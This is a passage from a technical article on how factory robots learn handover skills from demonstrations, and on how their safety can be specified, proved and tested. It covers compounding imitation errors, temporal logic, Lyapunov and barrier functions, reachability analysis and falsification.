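The five or six demonstrations needed in the grid aren't comparable to a worker's five, because each one is a single correct move from one square, and the grid has only four kinds of square. The team also tested the rule on eleven people, who taught simulated robots through an online interface. The robots stopped requesting demonstrations after seeing moves from about a quarter of the possible states, well before robots with simpler stopping rules did. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically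 significant. They needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, possibly because people choose informative examples and the simulated teachers chose at random. A robot that selects the situations to be demonstrated can reduce the number by a further 13% or so.

However, "enough" refers to average reward. A policy that hands over 49 brackets perfectly and cuts the worker with the fiftieth has low regret unless the reward function penalises a cut very heavily. The robot is trying to infer the size of that penalty, among other things, from five handovers in which nobody was cut.

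Trinh and colleagues also assume that the robot and the teacher describe the world using the same features. Suppose the robot's features include the bracket's position but not the direction of its edge. More demonstrations will then reduce the robot's uncertainty about position and shrink the bound towards zero, so the robot will report that it has enough demonstrations even though it has not taken the edge's direction into account.

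When the relevant feature is included, this kind of uncertainty can make a robot more careful. Brown and Niekum gave a simulated robot one demonstration that avoided red squares, which showed that red was worse than white but not how much worse. The robot still crossed red squares when it used the most likely reward function, but it went around them when it minimised the near-worst loss. A bracket robot built this way would turn the edge away from everyone until it had good evidence that the direction didn't matter.

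### A motion made for another body

Even if the worker did write a complete rule, and an assessor confirmed that all five demonstrations obeyed it, the robot's own motion might still break it. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) found that mimicking a human teacher wasn't enough for a robot to swing up a pendulum. The robot had to work out what the person was trying to achieve and find its own way to do it, which differed from the teacher's. Eder and colleagues note that the more the teacher's body differs from the robot's, the more the learned motion is likely to differ from the demonstration.

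The problem remains with hand-guiding, even though the recorded motion is the arm's own, because the worker helps produce that motion. Her hand steadies the wrist and absorbs small jolts. She is also the person taking the bracket, so her guiding hand and her receiving hand are coordinated, and if she hesitates, both stop. This coordination is lost when the arm works alone, and the recorded gripper positions don't show that it was ever there.

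A rule about the outcome transfers from a person to a robot better than a rule about the motion. "The edge stays ten centimetres from her hand" means the same whoever moves the bracket, but "follow this path at this speed" was safe only because of her reflexes. Eder and colleagues suggest attaching safety requirements to a physical model of the task, which a robot can use to plan its own motion. Such models also helped Atkeson and Schaal's robot learn faster.

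### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning learns only from the situations the teacher encountered. A small mistake can take the robot into a slightly different situation, where it has fewer examples to rely on and is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much these mistakes can compound.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and in familiar situations the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Each wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot in unfamiliar territory, and it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$. Adding up over all the steps at which it might happen gives

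$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 40 wrong steps. If the robot recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T$, or 0.2. At thirty steps a second, 200 steps take less than seven seconds. A ten-second handover has 300 steps, which raises the bound to 90 and the expected number with immediate recovery to 0.3.

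Most real tasks allow more recovery from mistakes than the worst case does. If the arm takes five steps to return to a familiar path after each mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is about one. MT3's replay avoids this feedback altogether because its motion doesn't depend on what the robot sees along the way.

The standard remedy is to collect examples of recovery. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the learner acts while the teacher states what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again and repeats the process. The error then grows in proportion to $T$, provided that the teacher could have recovered from a single mistake with limited further error. At the bench, this means letting a half-trained arm make mistakes with a sharp bracket while the worker stands close enough to correct it. A factory could use a blunt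 dummy for this stage if it weighs and handles the same as the bracket.

More recent theory suggests that plain behavioural cloning is often better than its reputation. The figure of 40 is partly a result of counting each step after the first mistake as a separate loss. If the whole handover is counted only as a success or a failure, the loss can't exceed the chance of making any mistake, which is about 18% here. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the usual training objective over whole sequences of actions. It finds that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward for an attempt is bounded and the same policy is used at every step.

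That result is most reassuring when the robot can copy the teacher's action exactly, as when it chooses between "left" and "right". A robot arm chooses joint movements from a continuous range, so its copy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth policy that always gives the same answer in the same situation can then make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the teacher's behaviour is smooth and the physical system is stable, meaning that a disturbance would die out under a fixed sequence of commands. For example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 3% at every step reaches 3.7 centimetres after 200 steps, more than a third of the ten-centimetre distance in the example rule.

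The 2025 result concerns worst cases. It doesn't apply if the demonstrations are sufficiently varied, or if the policy is more complicated, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, as many current robot policies do. Whichever side of the debate is right, a low prediction error on the worker's recordings gives an assessor only weak evidence about the motion, and somebody has to measure what happens when the arm acts on its own predictions.

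### Careless and hostile teachers

This section has so far assumed that the worker gives the best available demonstrations. But in the study by Trinh and colleagues, 14% of people's demonstrations in one environment and 8% in the other were suboptimal, even though some participants had designed the goal themselves.

Occasional bad demonstrations do limited damage. When the team deliberately added bad ones, the robot's judgement of whether it had seen enough stayed over 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were bad. The dangerous mistake, deciding too early that it had seen enough, became more frequent sooner, staying below 5% of cases only until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad, or one in a set of five.

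Trusting the teacher too much does more harm. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. When the algorithm assumed a nearly perfect teacher, with $\beta$ set to 50, its bound on the robot's policy was often too optimistic. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so an engineer who copied one of those values for a tired worker could easily become overconfident in the robot's policy.

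All these experiments treat mistakes as random slips, which tend to cancel out, whereas mistakes caused by a bad habit don't. Suppose the robot is deciding whether the worker wants the bracket's blunt or sharp side towards her, and assumes that she turns it the way she intends nine times out of ten. Each blunt-side demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of "blunt" by nine. Five of them give odds of 59,049 to 1, or 729 to 1 if one of the five is a slip. If three of the five are wrong, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the sharp side. The calculation is the same whether the teacher was careless or wanted to hurt a colleague.

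A hostile teacher can also plant a fault that appears only under a chosen condition. Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, the technique used to train image classifiers, and *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that tampering with training data can plant such a fault in a classifier. The classifier read normal street signs correctly but mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The fault partly survived retraining for another task, where accuracy fell by an average of 25% when the sticker was present. A robot policy with an equivalent fault would hand over brackets correctly in every routine test. The factory might not have a hostile employee, since the fault could already be present in a purchased model and remain after the worker's honest lesson.

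### Writing the rule down

If examples leave so much open, the obvious alternative is to state the rule directly. Engineers have used temporal logic for this since the 1970s, first for software. It extends ordinary logic, with its "and", "or" and "implies", by operators about time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field, describe the main ones: $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Signal temporal logic, a version for physical systems, adds measured quantities and time limits. In this notation, the bracket rule could be

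$$\Box_{[0,20]}\,(v \ge 0.01 \Rightarrow d \ge 0.10)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[0,20]}\,(h \ge 1).$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the gripper in metres per second, $d$ is the distance in metres from the cut edge to the nearest hand, and $h$ becomes 1 when the worker has the bracket. The formula means that for twenty seconds, the edge stays at least ten centimetres from any hand whenever the arm is moving, and that the worker receives the bracket within that time.

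The formula settles the question that the demonstrations left open, because it refers to hands and not to windows or screw holes. A computer can check any recorded handover against it and report the margin. If the edge never came closer than 13 centimetres, the arm met the distance requirement with a margin of 3 centimetres. Some learning methods can use that margin to shape the motion.

This formula is precise, but its distance limit applies only while the arm is moving. It therefore allows the accident that a protective stop can't prevent, in which a stationary arm holds the bracket out edge first. A better version would also restrict the direction of the edge whenever a hand is near, whether or not the arm is moving.

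Applying the formula also requires measuring $d$. The robot needs to locate both the cut edge and the hand, to within a couple of centimetres if the ten-centimetre limit is to be useful. Software that removes everything except the bracket from the camera image, as the Imperial College system does, can't evaluate the rule.

A computer could perhaps write the formula through specification mining, the automatic extraction of formal rules from data, which has produced formulas from demonstrations and from ordinary language. Manganaris and colleagues report that searching all of signal temporal logic remains intractable, partly because recorded behaviour provides little guidance. They suggest adding knowledge from large pretrained models or from simulation. Most policies trained with mined specifications have run only in simple simulated environments.

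Mining a rule from the recordings also brings back the original ambiguity, because a formula about the window fits the five handovers as well as a formula about hands. If the factory then verifies the skill against the mined rule, a pass shows only that the skill agrees with the recordings.

Ordinary language is more promising, because the worker can say things that she can't safely demonstrate. "Keep the sharp side away from me" excludes the window rule, but somebody still has to decide whether "me" includes her colleague, which surfaces count as sharp and how far "away" is. The worker knows the bracket but probably can't read the formula, and the integrator, who can read it, finished the job months before the first bracket arrived.

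As a compromise, the integrator could prepare a template when installing the arm that requires a marked surface to stay at least a given distance from any person, whether or not the arm is moving. The worker would then mark the sharp edge on a picture of each new part, and software would fill in the formula. She would supply only what she knows about the part, and someone trained in the logic would handle the rest. This fails if she marks the edge she always turns away and forgets another sharp edge.

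## Guarantees built into the learned motion

Suppose the factory does get a clear rule for brackets. It could let the worker teach freely and then check each skill against the rule. It could also choose a learning method that only produces motions with a certain property, whatever she demonstrates. An engineer proves once that the method guarantees the property, and every skill taught later has it. This suits learning at runtime because the engineer can finish the proof before the worker starts teaching. The protection she gets depends on which property the engineer has proved.

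### A velocity for every position

Most of this work describes a motion as a dynamical system, which here means a function $f$ that assigns a velocity to every position $x$ of the gripper:

$$\dot{x} = f(x).$$

One can picture the learned motion as a set of arrows, one at every point above the bench. The gripper moves a short way along the arrow at its current position, then along the arrow at its new position, and so on. The arm has no stored path or clock to follow, so if the worker bumps it, it carries on from wherever it ends up, and if she holds it still for ten seconds, it doesn't fall behind schedule.

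Her recordings supply arrows along only five paths, so software has to fill in the rest. In *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011) gave three demonstrations of a planar motion to three standard regression methods. All three methods produced false goals, which are points other than the target where the velocity drops to zero. One method put a false goal right beside the real one. At the bench, an arm that reached a false goal would stop in mid-air while holding a blade.

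### Why SEDS reaches its goal

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's own method is called SEDS, for Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems. It builds $f$ from a few linear systems, usually fewer than ten:

$$\dot{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)\,(A_k x + b_k).$$

Each matrix $A_k$ and its vector $b_k$ together describe one simple pattern of arrows. The weights $h_k(x)$ are positive, add up to one and depend on the position, so one pattern can dominate near the tray and another near the worker. Blending the patterns produces curved motions.

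It isn't enough for each pattern to lead to the goal by itself. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give a counterexample with the goal at the origin and

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -10 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under either matrix alone, every motion spirals in to the goal. An equal blend of the two has $-1$ on the diagonal and $-4.5$ off the diagonal, and it multiplies any displacement along one diagonal direction by about 33 every second. An engineer who checked the two matrices separately would therefore approve a robot that can accelerate away from its goal.

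SEDS therefore imposes two conditions on every component, where $x^*$ is the goal:

$$b_k = -A_k x^*, \qquad A_k + A_k^{\top} \prec 0.$$

The first condition makes every component's velocity zero at the goal. In the second, $\prec 0$ means "negative definite", so $e^{\top} A_k e$ is negative for every nonzero displacement $e$ from the goal. The velocity therefore always makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the direction pointing away from the goal. Both matrices in the counterexample violate the second condition.

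The proof takes a few lines. Let $V$ be half the squared distance to the goal, $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x^* \rVert^2$. Its rate of change along the motion is

$$\dot{V} = (x - x^*)^{\top}\dot{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(x)\,(x - x^*)^{\top} A_k (x - x^*) < 0.$$

Every term is a positive weight times a negative number, so the distance falls everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero. This makes $V$ a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease along the motion proves that the motion settles at its goal.

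The proof doesn't depend on the demonstrations. Learning selects the components that best fit the recordings from those that satisfy the conditions, so the arm goes to the goal even if the teacher is careless. The guarantee also holds after further lessons. SEDS can't update a model gradually, but Khansari-Zadeh and Billard describe merging an old model with a new one by pooling their components. The conditions apply to each component separately, so the merged model still satisfies them if both models have the same goal. The merged model may follow a different path from either original.

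The theorem guarantees only that the gripper keeps getting closer to the goal, with no time limit. An engineer could add one by strengthening the second condition. If every component reduces the distance exponentially at a rate of at least 0.5 per second, a gripper 40 centimetres away will be within one centimetre of the goal after at most 7.4 seconds. That would meet a twenty-second deadline for getting the bracket to the handover point, but it can't be proved that the worker will take the bracket.

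Khansari-Zadeh and Billard tested SEDS on real arms. After six demonstrations, an industrial arm learned to put small blocks into a container, and when someone moved the container 1.5 seconds into the motion, the arm changed course immediately. But when the arm started from the left of the container, it went round and came in from the right, because it had too few examples from the left. Adding some fixed the problem. Both routes satisfied the theorem, but at the bench the longer one might go through the space where the worker rests her forearm.

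### The arm may never back away

Since $V$ depends on straight-line distance, the gripper can't move further from the goal even for a moment. Suppose the bracket sits in a rimmed tray, 40 centimetres from a handover point at the same height. To clear the rim, the worker lifts the bracket ten centimetres straight up before moving it across, which increases the distance to 41.2 centimetres. SEDS can't reproduce this lift and will substitute a path that goes forward as it rises, perhaps into the rim. It would also cut out a detour made for safety, such as drawing the blade back from a colleague's elbow before bringing it round.

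In teaching material from EPFL, Billard, Mirrazavi and Figueroa (2022), in *Learning Control Laws*, show SEDS fitting most handwritten shapes well and failing on those that curve sharply or break the distance condition. They list several successors, some of which measure distance differently. One option is to replace circles around the goal with tilted ellipses:

$$V = (x - x^*)^{\top} P\,(x - x^*), \qquad \text{for instance } P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

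With the goal at the origin and the bracket 0.4 metres to its left, $V$ starts at 0.16. It falls to 0.13 after the ten-centimetre lift, so this version permits the lift. Another successor learns a smooth, reversible map that turns a winding motion into a simple one, then proves convergence for the simple one.

*SE(3) Linear Parameter Varying Dynamical Systems for Globally Asymptotically Stable End-Effector Control* (2024) extends the Lyapunov argument to orientation, which the guarantees above do not cover, so that the gripper provably turns to its goal orientation as well as moving to its goal position. If the goal is "blunt side towards the hand", the bracket ends up that way round from any starting angle. But the proof would also hold if the engineer had defined the goal orientation relative to the bench, which would repeat the mistake of the window rule. The proof also covers only the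 final orientation, so the edge may still sweep past somebody's wrist as the bracket turns.

### Staying out of a forbidden region

A motion that is guaranteed to reach its goal can still be unsafe. Suppose the worker stretches her left hand towards the tray while the arm is bringing a bracket to her right hand. A straight path to the goal always reduces the remaining distance, even if her left hand is in the way. Stability can make this worse, because if she pushes the arm aside, the system treats the push as a disturbance and brings the bracket back.

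Safety needs a second quantity. A barrier function $B(x)$ is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative in the forbidden region. In its simplest form, the requirement is

$$\dot{B} \ge -\gamma B,$$

where $\gamma$ is a rate constant chosen by the engineer. The quantity may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. It follows that $B$ never falls below $B(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

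Let $B$ be the distance in metres between the bracket's cut edge and the worker's hand, and let $\gamma$ be 2 per second. When the edge is 0.2 metres from a hand that isn't moving, it may approach the hand at no more than $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ metres per second. At 0.05 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. An arm that obeys this limit never touches her with the edge. The engineer has to measure $B$ from the edge because a barrier around the whole bracket would prevent the handover.

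If the hand moves towards the edge at 1.6 metres per second, the gap may still close at no more than 0.4 metres per second, so the arm would have to retreat at 1.2. That is nearly five times the top speed of the weak, slow Class I robots in the 2025 standard. A faster arm might reach that speed, but it would also need time to reverse and room to retreat. With a ten-centimetre margin around the hand, $B$ is 0.1 at the same distance and the required retreat speed rises to 1.4 metres per second.

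If an obstacle is stationary, the robot can always satisfy the condition by stopping, but stopping may not be enough if the obstacle is a moving hand. The theorem's guarantee applies only if the robot can always carry out a velocity that the condition permits, and this is least likely when someone reaches in suddenly.

### Combining the two properties

A robot needs to reach its goal and avoid people, and the two requirements conflict whenever a person is in the way. Nawaz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees*, resolve the conflict by ranking them. A neural network first learns a motion $f$ from the demonstrations without any guarantee. While the robot runs, a solver adds the smallest correction $v$ that satisfies

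$$\nabla B(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + v\big) \ge -\gamma(B(x)),$$

$$\nabla V(e)^{\top}\big(f(x) - \dot{x}^* + v\big) \le -\alpha(V(e)) + \varepsilon.$$

The first line is the barrier condition. The second is the Lyapunov condition, where $e$ is the robot's deviation from a target path, $\dot{x}^*$ is the velocity along that path, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot returns to it. The robot may violate the Lyapunov condition by an amount $\varepsilon$, which the solver penalises, but it may never violate the barrier condition. So if a hand blocks the path, the arm stops following it and goes round the hand or waits.

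The solver repeats this a thousand times a second. Because the robot follows a path rather than just a point, it can also learn repetitive motions that SEDS can't. It wiped a mannequin with a towel after two demonstrations and a whiteboard after three. Each task took three to six minutes of training. On thirty handwritten shapes, the network's paths were about half as far from the human ones as SEDS's paths were, measured by shape and ignoring timing.

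Some of these test conditions would be hard to meet at the bench. The moving obstacle carried motion-capture markers, which a worker's hand normally lacks. The experiments controlled only the gripper's position, so the proof didn't cover the direction of a blade's edge or the movement of the arm's elbow. The barrier in the formula depends only on the robot's position. Without an extra term for the hand's velocity, the condition never requires the arm to retreat, so at best the arm stops and the hand keeps moving into the stationary blade.

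In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) do all the training and checking before the robot moves. They train three neural networks together, one for the motion, one for the Lyapunov function and one for the barrier, and penalise violations of the conditions at sampled points. The software then checks thousands of other randomly chosen positions, adds any violations to the training data and retrains until it finds none.

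This search can't cover every point, so a final statistical test checks randomly chosen points. If 1% or more of the workspace broke a condition, the chance of 459 random points all passing would be less than 1%. If all 459 do pass, there is therefore 99% confidence that at least 99% of the workspace satisfies the conditions. Binny and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning and report both the confidence and the proportion of the workspace at 0.99 or higher.

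One per cent of a one-cubic-metre workspace is ten litres, which is easily enough to contain a worker's hand. The violations could also be concentrated beside the obstacle, where the barrier matters most. Where a violation occurs, the proof no longer rules out a collision, though the arm won't necessarily collide there.

Neural networks make Binny and colleagues' method more flexible than ABC-DS, which restricts motions and proofs to polynomials. When they compared the two using five demonstrations per shape, the new method was closer to the human motion on four of the six shapes for which both methods produced a result. On two other shapes, where some demonstrations passed through the obstacle, ABC-DS produced no satisfactory result, while the new method found a safe path of a similar shape. With obstacle layouts from the ABC-DS work, each method was closer on two of the four shapes.

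Learning a safe motion from unsafe examples would be valuable at the bench, but somebody must define the forbidden region with a formula, and the region must not move. Binny and colleagues also point out that ABC-DS offers an absolute guarantee of reaching the goal from anywhere, while their own method's guarantee is statistical and local. The size of that local region is unknown, and if a bump pushes the arm outside it, the arm might not come back.

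*Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a separate proof for each goal. The method learns a map that turns an irregular safe region into a ball, where the robot can move straight to any goal without leaving the ball. Mapping this motion back gives a path that stays inside the original region and reaches the goal. The guarantee would still apply if the worker moved the handover point by thirty centimetres, as long as the new point was inside the safe region, but not if a person moved into that region.

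### Barriers learned from safe examples

All these methods assume that an engineer can specify the forbidden region. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) instead learn the barrier from an expert's safe behaviour. They place a small ball around every recorded state and treat the union of the balls as potentially safe. Then they label a thin layer around this union as unsafe, although no unsafe behaviour has been observed there, and fit a smooth function that is positive on the recorded states and negative on the layer. Under conditions on the function's smoothness and the spacing of the data, the robot can provably stay within the region the layer encloses.

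This resolves the ambiguity of demonstrations cautiously. If the worker never turned the edge towards a hand, and the recorded state includes that angle, the robot will treat the angle as forbidden without anyone having explained why. But it will also forbid everything else she didn't do. Five demonstrations would allow motion only within five narrow tubes of space around the demonstrated paths, and a tray ten centimetres to the left could put the bracket outside all of them.

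Widening the tubes takes a lot of data. Filling a cube 40 centimetres across with samples two centimetres apart requires 8,000 samples. Covering orientation as well, at twenty steps for each of three angles, raises the number to 64 million. The worker's five handovers contain 1,500 samples. Robey and colleagues also assume exact knowledge of how the system responds to commands. They verified all the conditions for a planar problem and tested the method on two simulated drones avoiding each other, using some data from people playing a video game.

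A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), allows errors in both the model and the measurements, provided that someone can state an upper limit for each. The researchers learned to control a car in a driving simulator from camera images. In the bracket example, the factory would need to guarantee that the camera's estimate of a hand's position is never wrong by more than, say, two centimetres. That is much harder to guarantee for a gloved hand half hidden behind a bracket than for a lane on a simulated road.

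A robot's joint limits are easier to handle because they are in the manufacturer's data sheet and don't change with the part or with who is standing at the bench. An engineer can therefore deal with them before any teaching begins. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard left joint limits to later work, and SEDS may generate a gripper motion that the joints can't perform. Kinematic intelligence, EPFL's method for transferring a skill between different arms, does respect those limits. A factory that replaces its arm could then keep the worker's lesson, but it would still need to know whether the new arm's elbow passes closer to her.

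### When the task has several steps

A handover consists of reaching, grasping, lifting, presenting and releasing, and a proof for each motion doesn't prove that the sequence works. If the bracket slips from the gripper during the lift, the "present" motion is still stable. The arm travels smoothly to the worker and the Lyapunov function falls to zero, even though the gripper is empty.

*Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) divides a task into modes, which are regions of the robot's state where one step applies, such as "holding the bracket above the tray". A formula in temporal logic describes which sequences of modes are acceptable and what the robot should do after a setback. The continuous motion in each mode must leave only into the intended next mode, and it must reach that exit from wherever it starts. The paper proves that if both conditions hold, the robot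 can carry out any sequence of modes the formula allows. If someone knocks the bracket out of the gripper, the robot enters an earlier mode and continues from there.

A Lyapunov function provides the second property. The first is a barrier condition, which requires knowing where each mode ends. If a boundary is unknown, the method finds it when the robot unexpectedly leaves the mode, then records it and adjusts the motion. This is a reasonable way to learn how far a spoon can tilt before it spills, but the robot has to use a dummy to learn the angle at which a blade touches a finger.

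SymSkill, which learns a separate motion model for each action, relies less on formal proof and requires less work from the user, who doesn't have to write a formula or mark where one step ends. The software infers from the recordings which relations between objects hold before and after each action. Each motion model has its own goal and can steer the gripper back towards it if the robot is pushed slightly while running. If the push has undone an earlier step, the planner selects a new sequence of actions.

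The evidence for SymSkill's ability to recover comes from trials, which can't establish that every sequence is safe. The planner can also use only the relations it has learned, though an assessor could at least read the list of them and notice if the direction of the edge was missing.

### The case for learners that people can check

These methods rest on the idea that verification should influence the choice of learner from the beginning. *Structuring learning from demonstration to support verifiable robot control* (2026), a book chapter with examples from a humanoid robot that assists people, argues for this directly. Its questions are whether a system will work as its makers say, whether they know how it will fail, and what evidence they have about its behaviour after a failure. It concludes that robots taught by demonstration can best meet these demands when their internal models have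 a suitable structure and experts or end users contribute explicitly to the learning.

A SEDS skill for the bracket does well on the first question with respect to reaching the goal. An engineer can also predict that the arm will not react to a hand in its path, which is an important failure. SEDS helps little with the third question because its model does not represent a dropped bracket. Temporal logic imitation and SymSkill do better there because they represent the steps separately.

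An obvious objection to this approach is that the most capable robots are moving away from it. A vision-language-action model is one very large network, with no small set of matrices to constrain. A barrier for it would need a formula that separates images in which the edge is too close to a hand from all other images, and nobody has such a formula. Manganaris and colleagues suggest that the complexity that made such policies useful also limits confidence in them. They cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which scale with data and computing power tend to beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

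The structured methods have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which richer motion models make proofs harder to find. They prefer to leave the learned motion unchanged and put a separately certified supervisor beneath it.

The objection is more serious for some jobs than for others. Structured methods can easily handle carrying a rigid bracket half a metre from a tray to a person, and a factory would gain little by using a huge network for that motion. They are harder to apply to fitting soft foam covers into a narrow row, as BMW's trial robot did, because the foam changes shape as the robot handles it and there is no simple state on which to build a Lyapunov function.

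A factory could also have the large model recognise the part and choose the goal, and have a small dynamical system with proven properties perform the motion. The guarantee would then cover the motion but not the choice of goal. If the large model mistook the sharp end of the bracket for the blunt one, the arm would present the sharp end to the worker from any starting position, however often she pushed it away.

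## Testing and proving a new skill before use

If a learning method can produce a skill with a dangerous fault, such as confusing the two ends of a bracket, someone has to check for that fault before the first real handover. They may have only an afternoon, because the factory chose teaching by demonstration to start work on the brackets quickly.

In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) rank verification methods by how exhaustively they examine a system. More exhaustive methods need more computation and a simpler description of the robot and its surroundings. Tests can handle the most realistic systems, but they can't guarantee that a robot always meets its specification. The researchers argue that engineers need to combine methods in practice.

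### Checking every run of a simplified bench

A model checker is a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified description of a system. An engineer supplies a list of situations, the possible moves between them and a requirement in temporal logic. For the handover, the situations might include "bracket in tray", "held by the blunt end", "held by the sharp end" and "presented", each combined with whether the worker's hand is near. The program either proves that every sequence meets the requirement or returns a counterexample, a sequence that breaks it. For example, the bracket might slip during the lift, and the arm might pick it up by the wrong end and present the sharp end. Testers could easily miss this because it happens only after a slip.

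Model checking suits the order of steps in a task, which a planner such as SymSkill's already lists. It is much less suited to the motion itself, because there are so many states to check. With positions two centimetres apart, the grid that a learned barrier would need has 64 million ways to place the bracket. The worker's hand could be at any of the grid's 8,000 positions, which brings the total to 512 billion states, not counting the arm's joints.

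The list of situations also has to match reality. If "presented, blunt end first" counts as one situation, the policy has to behave acceptably from every position the label covers, and the camera system must never classify the opposite situation as this one. Manganaris and colleagues consider it usually unrealistic to assume that such a list describes the surroundings faithfully. Their main example of a learned controller checked this way is a simulated drone with a laser scanner, flying in two dimensions under simplified, linear physics.

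### Every position the arm could reach

Reachability analysis works with continuous positions and speeds instead of a list of separate states. It takes a set of possible starting states and calculates, step by step, a region that contains every state that could follow. If that region never touches the forbidden one, the engineer has proved that the skill won't lead to a forbidden state during the period covered. The calculated region may include states that the robot can't reach, so an overlap doesn't prove that the skill is dangerous.

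Keeping the region small is the main difficulty. Suppose the gripper is between 0 and 2 centimetres off target, and the policy halves the error $x$ at each step. A simple analysis treats the error and the correction as unrelated quantities:

$$x \in [0, 2], \qquad -\tfrac{x}{2} \in [-1, 0], \qquad x - \tfrac{x}{2} \in [-1, 2].$$

The calculated range is now three centimetres wide, but the true range is only one centimetre wide. After ten steps the calculated range is 115 centimetres wide, so the bracket could be almost anywhere on the bench, although the true error is at most 0.02 millimetres.

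Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, reduce this problem by tracking how the quantities depend on each other. Their software takes a neural controller or a planned series of actions, a model of how the system moves, and a limit on the error in the estimated state. It runs fast enough for a robot to recalculate the region while operating. They used it with a drone and a robot pushing a T-shaped block, including on real hardware, and tested it on systems with up to 72 state variables.

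The limit on error depends on how well the software interprets the camera's images. Two centimetres might be a fair limit for a bracket's position, but if the software confuses the bracket's two ends, its estimate of where the edge is will be wrong by the bracket's length. The model of motion may be a neural network trained on data, because contact between objects is hard to describe with equations. The proof then applies to the network's predictions, and a real bracket may slip in a way that the network doesn't predict.

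A policy that acts directly on images is much harder to analyse. A modest colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and the analysis would require knowing which images each arrangement of the bench could produce. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. Researchers have only begun to extend them to transformers and diffusion models, which the most capable robot policies increasingly use.

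Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a form of reachability analysis, models the robot and a disturbance, here the worker, as opponents in a game. It calculates the states from which the robot can avoid harm whatever the worker does. The engineer doesn't need to predict her behaviour, but if the model lets her hand move as fast as a person's can, no handover can be verified as safe, because any position that lets her take the bracket also lets her hit the blade.

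The standard calculation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with twenty values per variable has about four million billion points. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems, but training them requires either a lot of simulated experience or known equations of motion.

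### Looking for one bad handover

Finding one bad handover is easier than proving that there are none. Engineers call the search for a bad handover falsification. The software simulates a handover, measures how close the edge came to the hand, and then changes something, such as the tray's position or when the worker reaches. It keeps the changes that reduce the distance. If the closest approach is 13 centimetres in the first run, then 11, then 9, the software has found a violation of the ten-centimetre rule and can report the conditions that caused it.

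Random testing would often miss such a case. If one set of conditions in 10,000 is dangerous, 300 random runs have only a 3% chance of including it. A guided search can do much better when the distance shrinks gradually as conditions get worse, but it may not help if the danger appears suddenly, as when the camera software flips its estimate of the bracket's direction.

The software only has to run the policy, so the policy's size matters little. Even a vision-language-action model can be tested this way if the simulator can produce realistic images. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method from automated driving that deals with the camera separately. It first looks for perception errors that would make the controller dangerous, then for inputs that cause those errors. At the bench, this could mean establishing that perceiving a bracket as flipped is dangerous, then looking for lighting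 and angles that cause that error.

The engineer still has to decide what the simulated worker may do. Without limits, the search will soon find a worker who lunges at the blade, and no handover skill could protect her. If the limits are too strict, the search will miss a worker who reaches in half a second early. Even if the search finds no failures, the skill may still have some.

Ordinary simulation testing runs the skill under many plausible conditions, and software monitors check each run. Researchers have written such monitors for robot-to-human handovers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend measuring coverage, the variety of situations the tests include. If a worker can use either hand, reach in at three different moments and stand in four places, and the tray can be in five positions, there are 120 combinations. A thousand simulated handovers to a patient, right-handed worker who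 stands in one place cover only five of them, one for each tray position.

### Guarantees from simulated trials

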